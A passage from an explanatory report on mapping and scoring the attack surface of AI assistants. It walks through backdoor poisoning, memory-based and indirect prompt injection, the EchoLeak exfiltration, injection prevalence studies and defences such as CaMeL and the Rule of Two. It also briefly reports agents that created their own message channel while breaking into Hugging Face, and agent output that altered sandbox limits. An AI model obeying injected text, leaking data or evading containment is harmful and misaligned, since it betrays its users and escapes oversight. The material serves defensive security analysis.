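This is strong evidence against the idea that a large training set dilutes the poison, but weaker evidence about today's commercial models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters and go through much more training afterwards. Gibberish is also a crude effect, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor they planted, which switched a model from English to German.

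This entry point is hard for an assessor to check because it lies outside the product and in the past. The firm buying the email assistant can't list who wrote its model's training text, and the supplier may not be able to either if it bought the model from another company. As with the bank's loan model, testing the finished model doesn't rule out an attack.

### Tools, memory and other agents

Manadhata and Wing's metric adds up the items on each list, so a new tool adds one more term. But an agent can also combine tools. An assistant with ten tools that makes up to five calls per task has 111,110 possible sequences of calls. An eleventh tool increases that number by 59%, to 177,155.

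Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless. Ordinary programs also have functions that could run in many orders, but their developers write the permitted orders into the code. An agent's model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, so text in a web page can influence whether the agent next opens the contacts list or sends a file.

Certain combinations of capabilities are known to be dangerous. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who cited the developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. An email assistant needs all three to do its job. Removing one would help, but Fogel noted that researchers had already demonstrated attacks with only two.

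Safeguards can also become part of the attack surface. According to Poireault, Fogel said that a list of approved commands made some attacks easier, because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

When an assistant has memory, an attack can span several conversations. An attacker's message on Monday might lead the assistant to save a note that Anna Keller has a new address. On Friday the finance manager asks the assistant to send Anna the figures, and it sends them to the address in the note. Someone who examined only Friday's conversation would find an ordinary request and no hostile text.

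Attackers can also get in through other software on the same computer. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome that Manifold Security published in July 2026. Any other extension in the user's browser could get Claude to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The other extension needed no permission of its own to read them, because it used Claude's. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. Two customers with identical copies of the product could therefore have different attack surfaces, depending on that setting and on what else they had installed.

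Agents can create channels that nobody designed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, created one to exchange messages, and a map of the attack surface based on the design documents would have omitted it.

### The same interface, a different model

A supplier can replace the model without changing any of the entries on the map. The inbox, the tools and the settings page stay the same, so the metric gives the same totals, but the model may respond differently to text from any of them. After OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, ChatGPT had the same interface, but the model was much more flattering.

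Updates to ordinary software also introduce vulnerabilities, but an engineer can compare two versions of a program and find the functions that changed. Comparing two versions of a model may show that billions of numbers have changed, but not which inputs will now get a different response.

In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, several ways of mixing in the poisoned data produced backdoors that worked almost every time. As clean training continued, the backdoors weakened at different rates, and one that at first weakened faster than another was later the stronger of the two. Their initial success rates did not predict this. In the same way, if the firm tests the email assistant in March and the supplier updates the model in April, the test results apply to a model the firm no longer uses. The new model may well be harder to manipulate, but someone has to test it to find out.

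### EchoLeak

CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows several of these problems in a real product. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses how an outsider with no account at a company could have obtained its confidential data by sending one email to an employee.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal files, follow its instructions, and produce an answer that sent confidential details to the outsider's server.

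The data crossed several boundaries. A stranger's text got past Microsoft's injection classifier and entered the same prompt as the company's files. Information from those files then went into an answer that the stranger had partly dictated. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation". The details left the company despite a filter on links and a browser rule restricting which sites the page could contact, because one of Microsoft's own approved services passed them on.

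A diligent engineer could have listed nearly every component involved. Email is an obvious entry point, and the approved service was already on a list. But Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a map of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave, which it did through the display of the answer. Each component might reasonably have been rated low risk, and the danger came from connecting them through a model that treated a stranger's text as a request.

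Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, disclosed it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but the only known use was the researchers' demonstration. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside messages separate from internal documents in the prompt, and say that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to exclude outside messages in some situations. Excluding them restores a boundary but makes the assistant less useful to anyone who deals with customers.

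### How common prompt injection is

EchoLeak shows what skilled researchers can do, but not how often ordinary text contains an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) looked for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches, many of which were tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

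They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A count of injections therefore greatly overstates the variety of attacks, much as in the red-team results that Zorz describes.

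Not all of these injections were hostile. Site operators had placed 81% of those in Common Crawl on their own sites, while under 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. In the combined collection, roughly 4,000 aimed to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. A website owner who hides an instruction to stop an AI system from copying a page is using the same technique as an attacker, but for a purpose many people would defend.

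The team also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, for 5,200 runs. Small models followed the injected instructions in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed models from commercial developers did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and still followed it.

Across all the models, injections worked more often in plain text (3.9% of the time) than in HTML, the code that describes a web page (1.1%). Khodayari and colleagues explain that HTML preserves signs that a passage is hidden, whereas conversion to plain text makes it look like any other sentence. Some of the gap arose because HTML pages were too long for some models and produced errors in 20% of runs. Still, if the email assistant's attachment reader converts a line of white text into plain text, it removes the best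 clue that somebody meant to hide it. The attachment reader is ordinary software and may have no bugs, but it affects how easy the model is to attack.

These figures are a lower bound on how common injections are. The search covered known phrases, mostly in English, and would have missed text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. The success rates could be higher or lower for tasks other than writing a summary, such as operating a mailbox. They also come from mass-produced text that nobody had tailored to the tested models, so they are little guide to what an attacker as careful as EchoLeak's discoverers could achieve.

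Google scanned several editions of the same archive and also found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and instructions to keep AI away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated. But detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets.

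Practitioners worry more about prompt injection than recorded incidents would suggest. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. In August 2026 prompt injection came first again, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

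That may be right, but the databases would look the same if the danger were small. The ranking doesn't settle the question either, because OWASP gave practitioners' votes a weight of about 75% and its data on 7,714 incidents only about 25%, according to Cyber Security News. Figures on the attempts that companies block would be better evidence, but public databases of vulnerabilities and harms are a poor source for them. Opinion and data agree better about "excessive agency", which means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third in the ranking. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who calls it the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly.

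### Ordinary bugs in AI products

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it exaggerates how strange AI products are. If most of their vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs, engineers already know how to list and fix them.

The CVE list offers some support. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 entries published from 2021 to 2025. A system of AI agents sorted each entry into one of three groups: unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI". One part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it. The supply chain includes the software developers use to build and run models. The adversarial group covers attacks on the AI itself, and the system matched these to a NIST taxonomy.

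| Group | Share of all entries | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related entries | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two thirds of the AI-related entries were therefore ordinary flaws. EchoLeak partly fits this pattern, since Reddy and Gujral matched every step of the attack to a category from ordinary web security, such as broken access control, as well as to categories specific to language models. Fixing a conventional flaw at the right point would have stopped the attack.

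But these proportions depend heavily on what counts as AI-related. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a report by the security company Trend Micro that found over 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, up from about 1,600 in 2024. Fluency Security counted only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and found four in 2024, all of them prompt injections rather than ordinary bugs.

All these counts are also limited to flaws that the registry accepts and somebody chose to publish. The registry may omit flaws on a supplier's own servers, and if it followed NVIDIA's advice, it would also omit nearly all weaknesses in models themselves. The weaknesses hardest to list are therefore also the least likely to have an entry. A single entry for a prompt injection can cover an unlimited number of wordings, whereas a missing length check is usually one mistake in one place.

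Maugeri recognises the problem, reporting that some categories of the NIST taxonomy are underrepresented in the list and recommending sources beyond the public entries. A nearly empty category could mean that an attack is rare or that nobody reports it. Alhajjar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by examining the parts of an AI system instead of counting reports. Their finding that most classes of AI vulnerability are new is compatible with Maugeri's, because a catalogue of possible weaknesses can consist mostly of new kinds even if engineers spend most of their time repairing old ones.

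The sceptic's evidence gives a supplier with a limited budget good reason to keep patching ordinary software rather than spend everything on filters for hostile prompts. But it does not show that the CVE list covers the whole attack surface. Even if the email assistant's supplier fixed every bug with a CVE identifier, a stranger's attachment would still reach a model that can send the firm's files.

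## Scoping and scoring risk when the boundary is uncertain

A firm considering buying the email assistant can't examine every text that might reach the model, so its assessor has to choose what to examine, and that choice can determine the result. If the assessor tests only the language model, the assistant will pass even if its attachment reader skips every second page.

### Five choices that set the scope

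The assessor has to decide which system to examine, which uses, users and adversaries to consider, and what period the result should cover. A reasonable choice on any of these can exclude the most important risk.

| Choice | A reasonable answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System | The language model | The contacts tool, whose overnight update can put the wrong address beside a name |
| Uses | Routine office mail | A manager who sends unpublished results |
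| Users | Employees with an account | People whose salaries are in the files, and outsiders who receive the messages |
| Adversaries | Criminals outside the firm | An employee who edits the prompt, or another company's agent |
| Period | The week of the test | A new model next month, or a false note that the assistant saves now and uses later |

The system's boundary is hard to draw because AI products combine parts from several companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that there is no standard way to list these dependencies or record who is responsible for the connections between them. Suppose one company supplies the assistant's model, another the search tool and a third the mailbox. Each could assess its own part and find little wrong, while nobody checks whether a web page can lead the model to send mail, which is the kind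 of connection EchoLeak depended on.

A firm can also leave a system out of scope by accident. Researchers interviewed five organisations for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) and found that some were unaware of the AI in their operations.

The way a firm uses an AI system can change more easily than the software itself. If somebody forwards job applications to the email assistant and asks for a shortlist, that use may fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, even though the firm has installed nothing new. Ziosi and colleagues want assessors to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but say that most organisations don't list misuse systematically. They also warn that companies may describe a product so that it falls into a less regulated category.

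The period the evidence covers also matters. The UK assessment included publications up to 10 February 2024, almost a year before Aim Security found EchoLeak. That was a sensible cut-off for a report published in May 2024, but a firm relying on the report today needs to know that date. An assessment of a particular product should probably expire whenever the supplier replaces the model or adds a tool.

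### Khlaaf's case for assessing one use at a time

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that people assessing AI had borrowed methods from hardware safety and cybersecurity without the conditions that make those methods work.

For hardware, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, going through a machine part by part and asking how each part could fail and what would happen next. This works well for parts that wear out at measurable rates. But software failures are systematic, meaning the same fault produces the same failure whenever the conditions recur, so installing a second copy of the program doesn't help. Going part by part also misses failures that arise when working parts interact. Trained models are harder still to analyze this way, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

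Khlaaf objects that the cybersecurity methods are meant to protect a system from its surroundings, not the surroundings from the system. A threat model of the email assistant, for example, would have no obvious place for a mix-up between two people called Anna Keller. Khlaaf also considers threat scores subjective, and notes that they rate individual vulnerabilities rather than design problems. She would still use threat modelling, but as one part of a broader safety assessment.

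She proposes starting with an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its developers have to state where and when it may drive.

For AI, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the vectors (including the attack surface), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor considers how these interact, records each hazard with its severity and likelihood, and scores it again after any mitigation. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that under-represent some groups could miss a cancer when a clinic uses it on a patient who isn't white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B (critical and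 probable).

A general-purpose system may have no natural domain, and Khlaaf calls evaluating such a system without one "intractable" because it has too many possible applications. She proposes assessing each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The firm can therefore define a domain for its finance department's use of the email assistant, even if the underlying model has none.

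This answer helps, but it leaves much of the work to the customer, who usually knows least about the model. It is also less effective against attackers, because an invoice with a hidden instruction is still ordinary business mail, which falls inside almost any domain the firm could write down. A written domain limits only what the assessor has examined, so the firm also needs software that enforces limits on what the assistant does.

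### A checklist without a ranking

The UK assessment starts from the life cycle of an AI system instead of its use. The accounting firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University did it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They reviewed academic papers separately from government and industry reports, interviewed two experts and the five organisations, and collected 23 case studies.

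The resulting list arranges 32 vulnerabilities by phase: design, development, deployment and maintenance. The researchers labelled a vulnerability "AI" if it arises only because AI is present, "software" if it would exist anyway, and "AI/software" if either can cause it. Eleven are AI, six are software and fifteen are AI/software.

A list like this is useful before anyone has decided how the system will be used, and it reminds the assessor to ask about training data and old patches as well as prompts. But grouping risks by phase can mislead. The list puts prompt injection under development, as inadequate input validation, although the hostile text usually arrives after the product is in use. The label "AI" also fits some entries poorly, such as insider threats, which are not specific to AI.

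The researchers declined to rank the vulnerabilities because they thought a ranking would be subjective and had no basis in the literature. They also assessed each one in isolation. These were honest choices, but the firm still has 32 vulnerabilities and no advice on which to address first, and the assessment doesn't show attacks that combine several of them.

Khlaaf's method can supply some of what is missing. A firm that only rents the email assistant has little to lose if somebody steals the model, but a lot to lose if an attachment can control the assistant. The firm's assessor could use the UK list to find possible problems, then decide which of them matter based on the firm's own domain.

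### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the assessor gives the assistant 3,000 randomly chosen requests from the firm's past mail, and it sends every message to the right person. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the firm sends 2,000 messages a day, that still allows up to two misdirected messages a day.

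This assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, the product stays the same, and the assessor notices every failure. If the assessor catches only 70% of failures, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.7 × 3,000), or about one in 700.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Showing this by testing would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Developers of safety-critical software therefore rely on rigorous design and analysis as well as tests. Khlaaf points out that many of these techniques don't work on trained models, and that equivalents are missing or unfinished.

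The 3 ÷ n limit doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs. Adding known attacks to the test helps, but only against attacks like those. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Attackers who could study a defence and adapt to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

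Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a monitor blocked the sender after three attempts, the probability would be about 3%.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection in coding tasks against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced.

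| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap probably arose because some cases were much harder than others, so attacks succeeded early on the easy ones and kept failing on the rest. In the extreme case, a model always responds to a given text in the same way, so sending a failed message 99 more times achieves nothing. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance next time.

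Dependence between attacks also matters to an insurer. If 100 firms use the same assistant and each has a 1% chance of a successful attack this year, the insurer can expect one claim. But one new attack might work on all 100 firms in the same week.

### Severity scores

Security teams are used to fixed scores for software flaws, such as those from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but these fit AI products poorly. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that static scores don't reflect how AI systems change with new data and retraining. A flaw's severity also depends heavily on the product's permissions.

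CORTEX is a scoring method that takes more of the setting into account. It starts with a likelihood, L, from 0 to 5, based on how often the AI Incident Database records that kind of problem, and an impact, I, with a maximum of 5. These give a base value:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

where k controls how steeply the value rises (k = 0.12 reproduces the published scores). The final score is a weighted sum:

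score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, G is the level of regulation and oversight, T is technical exposure, E is how widely people can reach the system, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4. With the default values, it scores 0.76 in a general-purpose chatbot, 0.88 in a medical diagnosis assistant and 0.68 in an internal research model. Scoring each setting separately is an improvement on giving all three the same number.

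The formula also has some strange effects. For the chatbot, the last five terms add up to 0.438, so scores can only range from 0.438 to 0.77. Two problems have a likelihood of zero, although the database contains a few incidents of each, and they still score 0.438. Companies with externally audited AI management get a higher G, which makes their products look riskier. If the email assistant's supplier improved its safeguards enough to cut R from 0.60 to 0.40, the score would fall by only 0.03. The assessor could also reduce the impact rating, but the formula doesn't account for what the assistant is permitted to do.

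Muhammad and colleagues also run 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. They vary the likelihood by up to 10% of its value in either direction, so a likelihood of zero stays at zero every time. The spread of results therefore depends on the ranges they chose and is a poor measure of how uncertain the inputs are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, which seems to have happened here.

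A bigger problem is that the scores combine vulnerabilities with other kinds of failure and harm. Muhammad and colleagues report sorting more than 1,200 incidents into 29 "vulnerability groups", although the counts they list add up to 624. The groups include hallucinations, discriminatory outcomes, deepfakes and breaches of data-protection law. Many of these aren't vulnerabilities in the sense used here. A hallucination is usually an ordinary error, and a program that makes a deepfake may be working as its developers intended.

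Hallucination and label manipulation (tampering with the labels on training data) both score 0.705 for the chatbot, but they need different responses. The supplier can reduce hallucinations on average and check its progress by sampling. To prevent label manipulation, it has to control who can edit the data. CORTEX bases both likelihoods on past incidents, which are a poor guide to what attackers plan to do. It also groups deliberate label manipulation with inaccurate labels.

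A board with one budget has to compare accidents with attacks, which is a reason to merge their risk scores to some extent. It could compare severity on a common scale, but each likelihood should be labelled as either a measured rate or a guess about an adversary.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The best response to the boundary problem is to limit what the assistant can do, whatever it reads, rather than try to list everything it may read. The possible texts are practically endless, but the assistant may have only ten tools. Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to security designs from the 1970s, in which a small, predictable program checks every action against a policy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

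CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a well-known design of this kind. Suppose the finance manager asks the assistant to send the quarter's figures to the new address in Anna Keller's latest attachment. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. One model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program: open the attachment, find the address, fetch the figures, send them.
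2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the address, it gives the attachment to a second model that has no tools. This model can return an address, but it can't add a step to the program.
3. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policy. If the policy forbids sending confidential figures to an address from an outside document, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the manager to approve it.

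A hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. But a hidden line could still make the second model return a Northgate address, which the check in step 4 would have to catch.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that may contain injections. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and developers have to rebuild their agents to use it.

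AgentDojo is also flawed, because its completion rates under attack partly measure missing information. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injected text replaced the bill that the agent was supposed to pay. An agent could resist that attack and still fail the task because the bill was gone.

A simpler restriction, letting an agent call only the functions its task requires, also helps. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, enforced this restriction and reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 46–49% to 6–7%. The model saw descriptions of every function with and without the restriction, so the improvement came from the kernel and not from a shorter prompt. The attacks that still succeeded presumably needed only functions that the task allowed. For example, the restriction can't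 stop an email assistant that has to send mail from sending it to the wrong person.

These results come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test that had made the twelve broken defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules. With a small open model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which disguised the harmful action as a routine step, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey the attack's instructions. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

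Even a perfect check on actions would leave several problems:

- Many ordinary requests require the assistant to act on outside text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. CaMeL may ask the user to approve such actions, and people who see too many requests stop reading them.
- A hostile document can produce a misleading summary without any forbidden action. Preventing this is explicitly not one of CaMeL's goals.
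- CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker causes the program to stop with an error.
- If a user pastes in an outsider's text, the system may treat it as the user's own instruction.

*AgentArmor* (2025) identifies a related weakness in designs that hold an agent to a plan made in advance. These designs can't handle ordinary requests to follow the instructions in a document, such as "do what Anna asks in her email."

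Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a firm can apply without rebuilding anything. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property also covers changes inside the firm, such as deleting a database.

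The email assistant needs all three properties, so the firm would have to limit it to drafting messages, block its access to either outsiders' mail or private files, or have a person approve what it sends. The words "in one session" also need careful reading, because a note saved from a stranger's email can influence a later session. The firm should treat the assistant's memory as untrustworthy unless it knows who wrote every part. As with the trifecta, two properties can be enough for an attack.

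Limits on actions also help with accidents if the policy covers the action itself and not just the source of the data. CaMeL's labels would do little to stop a message to the wrong Anna Keller, because her address is in the firm's contacts. A separate list of people who may receive unpublished figures would stop that message, as well as the ones caused by the faulty update, the routine notice and the hidden line. It would probably not stop the message to the accountant's old address, which might still be on the list.

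A list of possible actions can also be incomplete, as EchoLeak showed. But finding every way data can leave a product is a much smaller job than predicting every text the product could receive, and an engineer can block one of those ways without knowing which attack would have used it.

### What experts have not settled

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, including security vulnerabilities, false information and unemployment. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the ratings covered the following five years.

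The experts estimated that, if current practices continued, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic" measures against the risks, they still put the chance above 5% for all 24.

These figures summarise beliefs, not measured rates. Experts rated only risks in their own areas, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The answers also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity.

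The severity scale shows how hard it is to score such different harms together. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so the scale had no level for a loss of $50 billion.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and better evidence might help settle this. Their disagreements over responsibility were mostly about values, such as how responsible a company that supplies computing power should be for what others do with it. The categories also overlapped, so an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under weapons or dangerous capabilities. The study didn't cover which safeguards work.

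Ziosi and colleagues also consider that last question open, because many safeguards for the most capable AI systems are too new to have a record in real use. Developers often decide what precautions to take by testing what a model can do, but there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of harm from those results. Where to draw the boundary of a system made of reusable parts is also unresolved. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a challenge to established risk management, not simply a failure to apply it.

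There is no agreed baseline for measuring risk. Some developers measure the extra risk of a new model against their previous model or a competitor's. The email assistant's supplier could do the same and report a small, acceptable increase with every version, while the total risk kept growing.
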